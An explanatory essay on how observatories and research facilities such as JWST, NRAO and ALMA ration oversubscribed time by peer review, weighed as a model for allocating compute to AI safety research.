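# Peer-reviewed allocation of facility time as a model for safety compute

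## What is rationed, and how a review committee divides it

Observatories, national supercomputers and synchrotrons (particle accelerators that produce intense X-rays for studying materials) receive far more requests for time than they can grant. Most let committees of scientists judge which applicants deserve it. Peer review may also offer a model for allocating scarce AI chips and access to the most advanced models. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, need both. The companies that control them need the same chips to train stronger models and serve customers. A publicly or internationally owned AI centre would probably face the same competing demands.

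Researchers outside the companies have modest computing capacity. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which a typical respondent could use about four GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, at a time. About 85 per cent reported no budget for cloud computing. That year, industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models, and the research institute Epoch AI identified none from academia. The survey covered all academic AI research, so alignment researchers may be somewhat better or worse off.

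More chips would solve only part of researchers' problem. A researcher who wants to study a company's newest model also needs the company's permission. The company may allow only queries to the model, or it may also allow researchers to fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples) and inspect its weights (the numbers it has learned) and internal activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). The term "model access" covers this whole range.

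Computing capacity, or compute, is also scarce inside the companies. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes three uses of it: capability research, which trains stronger models and tests better methods; safety research, which makes models less likely to cause harm; and service to customers. All three draw on the same chips, so an hour of chip time used for safety research is unavailable for the other two. In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". Gan reports that at least 73 per cent of compute spending in one AI company's 2026 accounts went to uses other than serving paying customers. The figure does not show how much of that went to safety research, and the 5 per cent that Gan assigns to safety research in the model is an assumption.

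In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told Tae Kim that OpenAI had lived with compute scarcity for many years and that its most intense internal conversations were about allocation. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* reported that he also complained in a company video that demand for OpenAI's products made it hard to launch new features and invest in research. An executive raising money for data centres has reasons to stress scarcity, but Gan's account of competing uses also suggests that compute is scarce.

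### The steps of an allocation round

Facilities that grant time by peer review mostly work in rounds. De Becker (2026) describes the usual sequence at telescopes in *How to access astronomical observation facilities?*, and synchrotrons and other laboratories follow a similar one. A round begins with a call for proposals, which announces what is on offer and the application deadline. Most telescopes issue one or two calls a year. CERIC (2023), a European network of laboratories with X-ray beamlines and other instruments, issues two and also takes some requests at any time through a fast route. Applicants send a scientific justification, often two to four pages long, with a technical part stating the instrument settings and hours they need. Staff check that each proposal is complete.

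Proposals then go through two kinds of review, often in parallel. In the technical review, facility staff check whether the instrument can do what the applicants want. In the merit review, experts judge the scientific value of the work. These experts form the allocation committee, which astronomers call the time or telescope allocation committee (TAC). De Becker says it typically has four to ten members. Every member marks every proposal, and one or two of them write a fuller report on it. The committee then discusses the reports and adjusts the ranking. Some committees instead send the proposals to outside reviewers and meet to discuss the reviews. The committee produces a ranked list, and the available time determines how far down the list proposals receive any.

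The National Radio Astronomy Observatory (NRAO) in the United States publishes its method in enough detail to follow the arithmetic. According to NRAO's *Proposal Review System*, panels for different fields of astronomy score each proposal from 0.1 to 9.9, with low scores the better ones. NRAO rescales the scores so that every panel has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, which removes the difference between strict and lenient panels. After a panel has met and agreed its ranking, a proposal in place R among N proposals receives the score

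10 × R / N.

A proposal ranked third of 30 scores 1.0, as does one ranked sixth of 60, so NRAO can merge the lists of all panels into one. A cut-off at 2.0 admits the top fifth of every list, so a field that submits twice as many proposals as another wins about twice as many awards, regardless of how important each field is considered. NRAO's allocation committee, which consists of the panel chairs, can correct for this to some extent. It weighs proposals against each other based on technical, scheduling and programmatic constraints, but does not reassess their merit.

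The committee recommends how to divide the time, and a director makes the final decision. At NRAO, the observatory's Director may change the committee's recommended hours and scheduling priority "in response to programmatic concerns". The *Phase 1 Call for Proposals* of the European Southern Observatory (ESO), which runs several large telescopes in Chile, leaves the final decision to the Director General. Staff then fit the approved projects into a schedule.

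Each round ends with reporting on use, though facilities differ in how seriously they take it. The European Commission's non-binding *European Charter for Access to Research Infrastructures* (2024) lists use and monitoring among the possible steps of access and encourages facilities to follow up on the results.

### Oversubscription

Oversubscription is the time applicants request divided by the time available. If they request 1,200 hours and the facility has 100, oversubscription is 12. De Becker collected figures for well-known telescopes and found none below 1. ESO's Very Large Telescope ranged from 2 to 5 over several calls for proposals, and the Hubble Space Telescope ranged from 6 to 12.

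The ratio does not translate directly into an applicant's chances, because a committee may cut the hours it grants or favour short projects. ESO handles about 1,800 proposals a year and about a quarter of them win time, according to Physics Today's *Research facilities strive for fair and efficient time allocation* (2024). Only one in eight succeed for the telescope that carries its most popular instrument. The ratio is also an imperfect measure of need, because rejected teams often apply again and are counted again, while scientists who see no hope may never apply. De Becker points out that observatories also have an interest in a high ratio, since it helps them argue for operating funds and new instruments.

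High oversubscription forces a committee to choose among proposals of similar quality. De Becker estimates that a few per cent of proposals are weak, a few per cent are excellent, and the remaining 80 to 90 per cent are good or very good. This is an experienced astronomer's impression, not a measurement. If it is right, then when 100 proposals request equal amounts of time and the oversubscription is 5:1, the committee can fill perhaps five of the twenty places with excellent projects and must choose the other fifteen from 80 or 90 that differ little. De Becker suspects that reviewers in this position start to look for reasons to reject.

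### Pool size, selection and delivery

A pool is a share of a facility's capacity that its managers set aside for one purpose or one class of user, and requests compete within it. Allocating facility time involves three decisions, made by different people at different times: how large each pool is, which projects win time within a pool, and whether an award becomes time that a researcher can use. Discussions of facility time often conflate these decisions.

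Funders, governing bodies and directors set the amount of facility time available before any proposal arrives, and the allocation committee normally has no say in it. The US Department of Energy funds many large facilities. Under its *Office of Science Designation of a User Facility Memo*, a laboratory seeking official status as a user facility should describe any capacity it holds back from the open programme, such as a director's reserve or a portion for its own scientists. Las Cumbres Observatory, a network of robotic telescopes, offers outside astronomers 425 hours per semester on its one-metre telescopes through its Open Access programme. Its committee of outside scientists ranks the proposals for those hours but cannot increase the total.

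Facility time is often divided into pools according to ownership and funding. Keck Observatory's *Observing Information* lists several communities with access to the Keck telescopes in Hawaii, including the University of California, Caltech and NASA, each with its own allocation committee. At the Gemini Observatory, which several countries share, each participant checks and ranks its own astronomers' proposals before an international committee meets. De Becker describes guaranteed time, which an observatory gives to a consortium that built an instrument or a country that contributed money. The European Commission accepts quotas and predefined user groups as long as the facility tells users about them clearly.

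For an applicant, the size of the pool can matter more than the quality of the review. Suppose a facility has 1,000 hours and reserves 50 of them for one field. If that field's scientists request 600 hours, the ratio of requested to available hours is 12:1 for them, even if it is 2:1 for the facility as a whole. Better reviewers would improve the choice among those requests, but the field would still have only 50 hours. A promised share can also fail to become a reserved pool. OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured to a safety team, but people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it received far less, from a budget the company reassessed every quarter.

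The allocation committee selects proposals within the pool, subject to the director's approval. Most public argument about fairness and bias concerns this decision, probably because applicants see the results and receive the committee's comments.

The facility's staff are mainly responsible for delivery, the step from award to usable time. NRAO assigns a priority to every approved project. Priority A observations will almost certainly take place, and the observatory schedules priority B on a best-effort basis. Priority C observations fill gaps, and priority D observations are unlikely to be made. A team with a C or D award may therefore receive no data despite passing the review. LCO counts the time users spend on the telescope, including overheads, against their allocation, but not time lost to bad weather or technical failures.

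When an award gives access to AI models, the researcher's own employer may also delay or block its use. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten programmes through which companies, universities and public bodies give academics AI models, credits or computing time. Nine stated who could apply, but six did not state how long access would last, and seven reported no measure of use or results. Lavinda found only three hidden institutional conditions in the application rules, far fewer than expected. The problems arose later in the process. At one US university, staff had to consult the information technology office before acquiring even free AI tools. A researcher who had won a workspace for 25 people asked that office for permission and, 18 days later, had received only an automatic ticket.

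That researcher was Lavinda, and one unanswered request cannot show how common the problem is. The study of the ten programmes is based on their public terms, and its two AI-assisted coding passes often gave different results on whether an award led directly to use. Still, at any facility, a count of awards does not show how many researchers started work, so Lavinda proposes that programmes also report first use, how long it took to reach and whether use continued.

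### Why public facilities ration by merit

Under the DOE Office of Science's definition, a user facility must be open to all interested users regardless of nationality or institution, and must allocate its resources by merit review. Users who intend to publish their results pay no fee, while those who keep their results private pay the full cost. In 1995, the executive council of the International Union of Pure and Applied Physics approved similar guidelines for large physics facilities, which Europhysics News (1996) printed. Under these guidelines, facilities should select experiments by scientific merit, technical feasibility, the team's capability and the available resources, without regard to affiliation. Visiting groups should not normally contribute to running costs.

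One reason for this practice is that taxpayers have usually paid for construction already, and competition is meant to ensure that their investment is put to good use. De Becker cites costs, in 2019 dollars, of about 395 million for the Very Large Array, a radio telescope in New Mexico that NRAO runs, and about 803 million for the ALMA radio observatory in Chile. Charging for access would also favour applicants with large budgets, and a budget is a poor guide to the value of an experiment. The physicists' union added that the numbers of guests exchanged among richer nations tend to even out over time, and that scientists from poorer regions contribute talent that fees would keep away.

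Established teams still have advantages under merit review. They know how to write for a particular committee, and De Becker observes that junior researchers often lack this preparation. Merit can also mean different things. The European charter distinguishes excellence-driven access, which depends only on the proposal's quality and feasibility, from priority-driven access, which also depends on whether the work serves a goal set in advance, such as responding to a societal challenge. A pool for AI safety research would be priority-driven, so someone would have to set the priority before reviewers could apply it.

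Other ways of rationing exist, and many facilities mix them with merit review:

- A manager can assign capacity according to the organisation's goals, which is quick and leaves applicants dependent on the manager's judgement.
- A facility can sell time, as the European charter allows under the name of market-driven access.
- Equal shares give every eligible group the same amount, but they fail when the smallest useful experiment needs more than one share.
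- A lottery saves reviewers from drawing fine distinctions; Alison Hatt, a consultant who studied review practices for a synchrotron in Berkeley, told Physics Today that facilities should use one only for proposals in the middle of the ranking, which none had yet done by September 2024.

Industrial use of research facilities is growing in Europe. In July 2026 the European Commission adopted six voluntary principles to ease companies' access to these facilities, as ERA Portal Austria reported in *Commission adopts Charter of Access for Industrial Users to RTIs* (2026).

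### The case of a shared frontier AI facility

A shared frontier AI facility is a proposed centre that several states or institutions would run jointly to train and study the most advanced models. Its owners would have to divide the chips between capability research, safety research and any users the facility served. They would also have to decide which outsiders may work with the models and how closely.

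A committee of scientists could plausibly rank safety projects at such a centre much as it ranks telescope proposals. It is less clear that this would secure any compute for safety research, since the owners could shrink the pool whenever a training run fell behind schedule. Telescopes, synchrotrons and supercomputers offer evidence on how well committees choose, and on what, if anything, has kept a pool intact when the people above the committee wanted the capacity for something else.

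## Expert panels at the James Webb Space Telescope

The James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) is an infrared observatory that NASA developed with the European and Canadian space agencies. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) in Baltimore operates it and holds one main competition a year for observing time. Astronomers submitted 2,930 proposals to the fifth competition, Cycle 5, which *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection* (Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz, 2026) describes as a record for any major observatory. The institute publishes its rules and results, so readers can see how expert panels work when they must reject more than nine proposals in ten.

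### From call to schedule

The institute issued the call on 1 August 2025 with a deadline of 15 October. It gave extensions to some applicants after a partial US government shutdown interrupted their work. It disqualified 75 proposals, mostly for breaking the rules on formatting, length or anonymity. Of the 2,855 that remained, 2,568 were requests for observations totalling 99,782 hours. About 8,000 hours were available, so the time was oversubscribed by roughly 12.5 to 1. Most of the other proposals were for theory or for work on data Webb had already collected.

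About 550 astronomers served as reviewers. Eighteen discussion panels, with 191 members besides their chairs, met by video. Another 322 people served on eight external panels, whose members work separately and never meet. Two executive committees, one for objects in and around our own galaxy and one for the universe beyond it, brought together the chairs and vice chairs of the discussion panels. The length of a proposal largely determines who reviews it. STScI's *JWST Cycle 5* (2026) gives the results by size:

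| Size class | Hours requested | Main reviewers | Approved | Hours awarded | Odds per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very Small | up to 20 | External panels | 105 | 1,116 | 1 in 9.6 |
| Small | over 20, up to 50 | Discussion panels | 70 | 2,409 | 1 in 14.2 |
| Medium | over 50, up to 130 | Discussion panels | 40 | 3,054 | 1 in 11.3 |
| Large | over 130 | Executive committees | 10 | 1,430 | 1 in 11.1 |

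Small proposals were the least likely to be accepted, but not necessarily because reviewers liked them less. The institute divides hours, rather than awards, among the classes, so the number of winners in a class also depends on how long the winning projects are.

Reviewers received the proposals on 12 November and had until 9 January 2026 to submit preliminary grades. The discussion panels met in the first week of February and the executive committees in the second. The institute's director, who makes the final selection, considered their recommendations on 5 March, and applicants heard the outcome on 13 March. Cycle 5 observations were due to start on 1 July, eight and a half months after the proposal deadline. At Webb, staff carry out the technical review after the merit review rather than alongside it, and before observations begin. An award does not guarantee data within the year. About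 20 per cent of the telescope's time between July 2026 and June 2027 goes to projects from earlier cycles, and some Cycle 5 projects will likewise have to wait.

STScI's *JWST Call for Proposals for Cycle 6* (2026) offered up to 7,700 hours, with a deadline of 30 September 2026 and panel meetings in February 2027. By early December 2026 the institute did not appear to have released any submission figures. If astronomers requested only as many hours as for Cycle 5, oversubscription would rise to about 13:1.

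### How a panel reaches its ranking

STScI's *JWST Proposal Selection Procedures* lists three equally weighted criteria, each graded separately: the project's impact within its subfield, its impact outside that subfield, and whether the plan is feasible and suited to Webb. For instance, a proposal to study the icy bodies beyond Neptune gets one grade for what it would add to knowledge of those bodies and another for what it might reveal about how planets form. Some graders know the subject closely and others work in more distant areas, so applicants have to persuade both groups.

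Five external reviewers grade each Very Small proposal, and the institute ranks the proposals by those grades. Members of the discussion panels first grade proposals alone. Each panel then discusses only the 30 to 35 per cent with the best preliminary grades, and members grade those again. The other two-thirds fail on their preliminary grades. In Cycle 5, about 1,000 observing proposals were Very Small and went to external reviewers rather than discussion panels, so only about a fifth of all observing proposals can have had a panel discussion.

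Each panel has a fixed number of hours to award, which the institute calls N. Suppose N is 400 and a panel receives 100 proposals for 50 hours each. The panel discusses the best 30 to 35 and carefully ranks enough of the top proposals to fill 2N, or 800 hours, which in this case is sixteen. It recommends the first eight, which use all 400 hours. The ninth to sixteenth presumably serve as a reserve in case a higher-ranked proposal drops out.

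The institute tells Webb's reviewers to recommend or reject each proposal as it stands, without removing targets or hours, so a team that pads its request risks getting no time at all. Committees at some other telescopes can give each team less time than it requested, which lets them approve more proposals.

With so many applicants, several teams may propose much the same science. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz explain that the rules allow this, but that a panel may reject one of the proposals as an inefficient use of the telescope. Chairs and vice chairs recommend how to settle such cases. They also see the likely winners from the external panels beforehand, to spot overlaps there. Avoiding overlap saves telescope hours but loses an independent check on the result. The institute is stricter about repeated observations, which it defines as those of the same target with the same instrument and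 settings and an exposure time within about a factor of four. A team that wants to repeat one must give a clear scientific reason.

Panellists also apply for telescope time themselves. In Cycle 5, about 10 per cent of their proposals succeeded, against 9 per cent for all applicants. Of the 28 proposals that went to a panel on which one of the applicants sat, seven succeeded, or 25 per cent, compared with 18 of the 215 panellists' proposals that went to other panels, or about 8 per cent. Seven successes are too few to prove favouritism, and panellists may write their best proposals in the field they know best, but anonymity clearly has not settled whether panels favour their own members.

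### Hours in proportion to requests

The most consequential number in this process is N, and the panels do not choose it. The institute divides the available hours among the discussion panels in proportion to the hours that applicants request from each, with separate sums for Small and Medium proposals. If applicants request r hours from one panel and R hours from all the panels together, and H hours are available, the panel receives

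N = H × r / R.

Therefore r / N equals R / H for every panel, so all panels are equally oversubscribed. Measured in hours, an astronomer in a crowded field has no worse chances than one in a quiet field.

A field's share therefore also depends on how much time its members request. Suppose 8,000 hours are available and researchers request 100,000, of which planetary scientists request 20,000. The planetary panels receive 1,600 hours. If planetary scientists request 40,000 hours the next year and requests from other fields stay the same, total requests rise to 120,000 hours and the planetary panels receive about 2,667. The other fields' allocation falls from 6,400 hours to about 5,333, even though no reviewer has decided that planetary science has become better or more important.

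Rejected proposals also count towards the total. In the first year of this example, another 100 hours of requests would give the planetary panels about six more hours to award, even if the proposal behind them had no chance of being accepted. A team gains little from exaggerating its own request, because the extra hours go to the whole panel and reviewers may mark the proposal down, but its field does gain. The institute limits the most obvious abuse by disqualifying near-identical proposals from the same team, and Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz report that the people who submitted the most proposals in Cycle 5 won nothing. A field can still enlarge its share by submitting more sound proposals, or by requesting more time in each.

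STScI (2026) described the selection as balanced across science topics, "with a distribution that matches the submitted proposals". The formula nearly guarantees this match for Small and Medium projects, so the match is not evidence that the panels judged the fields to be of equal merit. In Cycle 5, proposals on galaxies in the distant universe received 27 per cent of the awarded hours and those on interstellar gas and dust received 5 per cent. The executive committees have more freedom because they compare Large proposals from several fields directly, but Large proposals account for less than a fifth of the hours.

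The institute also divides time among the size classes according to demand. For Cycle 6, STScI's *JWST New Features and Updates* lists expected totals of about 1,000 hours for Very Small projects, 2,300 for Small, 3,000 for Medium, and 1,400 for Large and Treasury (Treasury projects produce data for the whole community to use). The exact figures will depend on the proposals submitted.

There is a good case for the rule because it spares a mixed committee a potentially long argument over whether research on planets matters more than research on galaxies, and because the division of time shifts with astronomers' interests. NRAO's percentile ranking has a similar effect, though it counts proposals instead of hours. But both methods use demand as a measure of worth, so a promising young field with few applicants gets little time unless someone above the panels steps in.

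Safety research at a shared AI facility could easily be in that position. If safety and capability teams competed under Webb's rule, and safety teams made 5 per cent of the requests, the safety panel would get 5 per cent of the accelerator-hours (an accelerator-hour is one AI chip used for one hour). Capability teams could increase their share just by planning bigger training runs.

### What anonymity changed

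The institute introduced dual-anonymous review, in which neither proposers nor reviewers know who the others are, for the Hubble Space Telescope in 2018 and for Webb in 2021. It hoped mainly to reduce gender bias. Applicants must leave out names and institutions, and may not claim earlier publications as their own or mention that a project is a student's thesis. Reviewers wait until the ranking is complete to check whether the teams behind the highest-ranked proposals have the necessary expertise. In Cycle 5, 22 of the 75 disqualifications involved breaches of anonymity, and another 26 proposals drew warnings for the same reason.

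Christine Chen, who led Webb's science policy group, told Physics Today in 2024 that gender bias at Hubble had fallen from about 5 per cent to around 1 per cent. She presumably meant the gap between the success rates of proposals led by men and by women. Students led 12 per cent of the successful Webb proposals in 2023, compared with 1 to 2 per cent before dual-anonymous review. Webb began regular science operations only in 2022, after the change, so the earlier figure probably comes from Hubble. If so, the two figures differ in telescope as well as review method.

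Even for Hubble alone, comparing the years before and after the change cannot isolate the effect of anonymity. The institute switched all applicants at once, which left no comparison group under the old system. The mix of applicants, the choice of reviewers and the reviewers' awareness of bias may also have changed over the same period. With a few hundred winners a year, a gap of a few percentage points can also change by chance. A stronger test would give the same proposals to two sets of reviewers and show the applicants' names to only one set.

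Other facilities have had similar experiences. The Environmental Molecular Sciences Laboratory in Washington state, which lends out microscopes and other instruments, tried dual-anonymous review in 2022. Rick Washburn, who manages its user programme, reported measurable gains for new applicants and for gender equity. B-G Andersson, who oversaw time allocation for the airborne observatory SOFIA, found that panels kept to the science and that members "aren't tempted to try helping their friends". These are the impressions of people who ran the reviews, but they agree with each other and with the Hubble figures. Anonymity probably reduced bias, but it is uncertain by how much.

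In Cycle 5, 111 of the 240 people who led winning proposals, or 46 per cent, had never led a Webb project. This is hard to attribute to anonymous review alone, because the telescope is young, most astronomers have never led a project on it, and the institute's results do not give the share of first-time applicants among unsuccessful applicants.

In the preprint *An update to Allocating Time on Scientific Platforms in Outer Space*, Williams used regression on 1,208 Webb programmes from the first five cycles to estimate how strongly each project characteristic is associated with more observing time when the others are held constant. Williams's earlier paper in *Research Policy*, on the first three cycles, had found progress towards less bias by the lead scientist's gender, institution and country, though the gender gap was possibly returning. It also found that larger teams and projects that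 release their data without a period of exclusive use tended to receive more time. The update broadly supports these findings and also finds that projects led from the United States, and those led by people with earlier Webb experience, now tend to receive more time.

The sample behind these results appears to consist of approved programmes. If so, the regressions explain how many hours a winner received, not who won. Webb's reviewers do not trim requests, so a winning team receives roughly the hours it requested, and large teams may plan longer projects. Open data probably go with long awards for a similar reason, since the projects that the executive committees recommended in Cycle 5 all release their data immediately.

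The success rates for Cycle 5 point in the same direction as Williams's finding about the United States, but only mildly. Proposals led from the United States and Canada each had a success rate of 9.3 per cent, compared with 7.9 per cent for those led from the European Space Agency's member states. The European gap is wider in hours, as European-led teams received 6.1 per cent of the hours they requested, compared with 8 per cent for all applicants. These figures are not adjusted for the field or size of the projects.

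### Do crowded competitions favour safe proposals?

A common complaint about heavy oversubscription is that it makes panels cautious. Burçin Mutlu-Pakdil, an astronomer at Dartmouth College who has won time on Hubble and other telescopes, told Physics Today that applicants have to convince an observatory "that there is no risk". They must also argue that the observation will matter whatever it finds. She simulates her observations before applying.

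Averaging could produce this effect without any reviewer intending it. Suppose five reviewers mark two proposals out of ten. The safe proposal receives 8 from everyone and averages 8. The bold one receives 10 from three reviewers and 4 from the other two, and averages 7.6. If both are near the cut-off, the safe one is selected, even though most reviewers preferred the other. Preliminary grading further disadvantages bold proposals, because one that divides reviewers may miss the top third before its supporters can argue for it.

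The evidence that this happens often is thin. Mutlu-Pakdil described her own experience of applying for telescope time, and the arithmetic shows only that averaging can have this effect. Two of Webb's three criteria reward impact, which ought to help ambitious projects. Cycle 5 included some, among them a 5.6-hour attempt to move towards the first detection, by light, of a lone black hole left by a dead star. Proposals that wait for an unpredictable event, such as an exploding star, are also risky. Seven of 94 succeeded (7.4 per cent), compared with 8.8 per cent of observing proposals in general, a difference too small to mean much. To settle the question, someone would have to find out what became of the ideas in rejected proposals that divided reviewers.

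Some features of Webb's system give unusual projects a better chance, whether or not by design. Each size class has its own hours, so a risky five-hour project competes with other short projects and not with a 150-hour survey. The institute also runs special initiatives to encourage particular kinds of work. One, new in Cycle 5, invites long-term monitoring and lets a team book time in up to five annual cycles instead of the usual three. A project on the changing seasons of Uranus won 14.4 hours in each of five cycles this way. In all, five of 49 monitoring proposals succeeded, as did six of 33 under a second initiative, for work that prepares for NASA's Roman Space Telescope. Cycle 6 adds a third, for a planned observatory that would study habitable planets. The institute encourages astronomers to apply under these initiatives but does not say that it reserves hours for them, so they do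 more to attract such proposals than to protect them in the panels' rankings.

Very long projects are a harder case. The largest award of main observing time in Cycle 5 was 196 hours, and the regular committee seldom approves more than about 300. Cowing (2026) reported in *Call For White Papers On Multi-Cycle Treasury Concepts With JWST* that the institute asked astronomers to submit ideas by 4 November 2026 for projects that need more time than that. It also invited papers from anyone worried about the plan. Outside experts will assess the ideas, and their advice will help the institute and NASA decide whether to open a competition for such projects. Since the telescope's hours are limited, the time would presumably come from the existing size classes.

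Reviewers, too, are in short supply. Chen said in 2024 that the institute had needed 600 of them for one cycle and that recruiting them was hard. EURECA's *JWST Cycle 4 Reflections* reports 2,377 proposals for Cycle 4, and Cycle 5 drew nearly a quarter more the following year. The institute reminded applicants, some of whom now write with generative AI, that submitting more proposals does not raise their chances. In December 2025, the telescope's users' committee heard options for coping with the growing numbers, according to STScI's *The Report from the 19th JSTUC Meeting Is Now Available* (2026).

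In Cycle 6, most Small proposals will go to the external panels, which hold no discussions. The exceptions are proposals about the Solar System or interstellar gas and dust, those to observe unpredictable events, and Treasury projects. Very Small and Small proposals made up about 2,000 of the 2,568 observing proposals in Cycle 5, so if the mix stays the same, most applicants' proposals will be judged without a panel discussion. The institute has also warned the leaders of Cycle 6 proposals that they may have to review for Cycle 7 or find a willing colleague on their team to do it.

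## Reviewing by applicants at the ALMA observatory

Applicants to the Webb telescope may soon have to review each other's proposals. The Atacama Large Millimeter/submillimeter Array (ALMA), a group of linked radio dishes in Chile, has required this of its applicants since 2021. Under this system, called distributed peer review, every applicant team reviews a few rival proposals, and the observatory combines the rankings without holding a meeting. ALMA used panels for its first eight rounds and has individual reviewers' marks from both systems, so its records show how much experts differ and how far a panel's discussion brings them together.

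### Why ALMA gave up panels

In 2011, 49 reviewers judged 919 proposals for ALMA. By 2019, the observatory needed 158 reviewers, on 25 panels, for 1,759 proposals (Carpenter and Corvillón 2026, *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*). Over those years a panel had six to eight members and about 100 proposals, and each member scored every proposal unless they had a conflict of interest. Adding panels eased the load somewhat. *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (Donovan Meyer, Corvillón et al. 2022) puts the typical load in 2019 at 75 proposals. But each new panel added travel costs and required more astronomers willing to give up the time.

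The alternative that ALMA chose began with Michael Merrifield, an astronomer who had three weeks to assess 113 proposals as a reviewer at ESO. He estimated that spending 15 minutes reading each proposal and five minutes scoring and commenting on it would fill a working week, and he thought nobody could compare the first proposal fairly with the last. He worked out a different system with Donald Saari, an expert on the mathematics of voting.

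### A reward for matching the consensus

*Telescope time without tears* (Merrifield and Saari, 2009) describes a scheme in which each applicant ranks m proposals from the same subfield. Applicants who don't submit their rankings by the deadline are disqualified. The organisers combine the rankings using a version of the Borda count, a voting rule. The top proposal on a reviewer's list gets m − 1 points, the next gets m − 2, and the last gets none. The points from all reviewers determine the final order.

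Applicants who judge their rivals have an obvious reason to mark down the strong ones. Merrifield and Saari therefore asked reviewers to predict how the astronomical community would rank the proposals, and rewarded good predictions. They gave each reviewer a score

Q = 1 − D / int(m²/2),

where D adds up how many places each proposal lies from its position in the combined list, and int means rounding down. With ten proposals, a reviewer who matches the consensus exactly scores 1. Swapping two neighbours gives D = 2 and a score of 0.96, and a complete reversal gives D = 50 and a score of 0. Reviewers with high scores see their own proposals move up a few places, and those with low scores see them move down. Someone who buries a good rival proposal therefore risks damaging his or her own.

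Merrifield and Saari tested the idea on 100 imaginary proposals. They assumed that honest reviewers could not distinguish proposals within ten places of each other but otherwise ranked them correctly. In one run, 85 per cent of reviewers were competent, 10 per cent ranked at random and 5 per cent deliberately reversed their lists. Q separated the three groups fairly well, and dropping the worst reviewers improved the final ranking.

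The assumption about honest reviewers greatly overstated how much they agree. It implies that two of them would put a random pair of proposals in the same order about nine times in ten, but ALMA's reviewers do so less than six times in ten. A random ranking of ten proposals scores about 0.34 on average, and honest reviewers who disagree as much as ALMA's do would often score no better. A penalty for low scores would therefore fall on many reviewers who had done nothing wrong.

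The reward might also make reviewers cautious. A reviewer who admires a risky proposal but expects others to dislike it does better by ranking it low. Merrifield and Saari thought this might be the greatest danger of their scheme. They suggested telling all reviewers to favour exciting, speculative work, so that each would expect the others to do the same.

### ALMA's version

ALMA adopted the duty to review and the penalty for not reviewing, but not the reward for agreeing with other reviewers. Donovan Meyer and colleagues note that this reward could put reviewers at a disadvantage for honest differences of opinion. Without it, ALMA's reviewers have no special reason to guess what others think, but they also have less reason to review carefully.

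The leader of each proposal names one member of the team as its reviewer. Students may review if they have a mentor with a doctorate. Software assigns each reviewer a set of ten proposals based on expertise, and someone who reviews on behalf of two proposals receives two sets. Each proposal receives exactly ten reviews. Reviewers rank the proposals in each set from 1 (best) to 10 (worst) and write comments, which ALMA passes on to the applicants unedited. If a reviewer does not submit the ranks and comments, ALMA cancels the reviewer's own proposal, however good it is. In 2021 reviewers completed 1,492 of 1,497 sets on time, and after a short grace period ALMA rejected only one proposal for missing reviews.

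In an optional second stage, reviewers can read each other's anonymous comments and change their rankings. Carpenter and Corvillón found that only 6.5 per cent of ranks changed, mostly by one place. ALMA then combines the ranks and adjusts them so that each broad field of astronomy gets a proportional share of high ranks. Panels still review the largest projects, which make up about 2 per cent of proposals.

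Distributed review has also changed who reviews proposals. Europe, North America, East Asia and Chile have fixed shares of ALMA's time, and the observatory used to choose panel members in roughly the same proportions. It now takes whichever reviewers the applicants name. Chile has 10 per cent of the time but has supplied 3 to 6 per cent of the reviewers, while Europe has about 34 per cent of the time and has supplied 37 to 41 per cent of the reviewers. Countries that share the cost of a facility could reasonably object to such an imbalance.

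### What changed in the rankings

Carpenter and Corvillón compared eight rounds of panel review with five of distributed review, covering more than 20,000 proposals and 160,000 reviews from 2011 to 2025. Most patterns held under both systems. Proposals led from Europe and North America ranked above average, those from first-time applicants ranked below average, and the success of men and women differed little. Under either system, the best-ranked 15 per cent of proposals covered about 87 per cent of the scientific keywords applicants used. Panels can deliberately balance topics, but at ALMA they did not select a wider range of science than distributed review did.

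Under applicant review, astronomers who had applied in every round lost much of the advantage they had under the panels. East Asian proposals improved steadily from 2022. Applicants may have learned what makes a proposal competitive by reading their rivals' proposals, but applicants from Chile read them too and did not improve. Proposals requesting the most time also did better than before, probably because ALMA had begun to encourage ambitious projects.

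None of these shifts can be confidently attributed to distributed review. ALMA introduced dual-anonymous review in the same round, and also changed its pool of reviewers and, later, how it matched them to proposals. The decline of the most experienced applicants began in 2019, when ALMA still used panels but had started shuffling the names on each proposal, so anonymity is the likelier cause. Both authors also work for the observatory, and Carpenter introduced the new system.

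A trial at ESO provides a cleaner comparison because the same proposals went through both kinds of review. In 2018, 172 applicants volunteered to review each other's proposals while ESO's regular committee judged them as usual. In *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning*, Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues (2020) repeatedly drew two groups of three reviewers for the same proposal. When one group placed a proposal in the top quarter, the other did so about 40 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. Members of the regular committee agreed at the same rate before their meeting. However, the trial did not affect who got telescope time, so the volunteers had nothing to gain by marking rivals down.

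### How often reviewers agree

Carpenter and Corvillón measured agreement by taking pairs of proposals that the same two reviewers had judged and counting how often both reviewers ranked them in the same order. Random rankings would give 0.5. Under distributed review the fraction was 0.56 to 0.57, about the same as for panel members before they met. After a panel discussion it was 0.63 to 0.71.

Under distributed review, about 26 per cent of proposals were ranked first by one reviewer and last by another. If all ten reviewers ranked at random, this would happen to about 41 per cent. Some of these clashes arise because a decent proposal can come first in a weak set and last in a strong one, but the panel records show that the new system does not cause most of the disagreement. Simulated sets of ten, built from panel members' marks, had a spread of ranks within 2 per cent of that under distributed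 review. Panel members had always disagreed this much before their meetings, but applicants had not known because they received a single agreed report.

Agreement between two reviewers can be turned into an estimate of how far to trust the average of ten. Suppose that reviewers' scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that the scores of any two reviewers have correlation r. For a given pair of proposals, each reviewer has a difference in scores, and these two differences also have correlation r. The probability that they have the same sign, so that both reviewers prefer the same proposal, is

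p = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π.

Rearranging gives

r = sin(π(p − 0.5)).

When p is 0.565, r is about 0.20. One reviewer's score therefore tells us little about what another will think.

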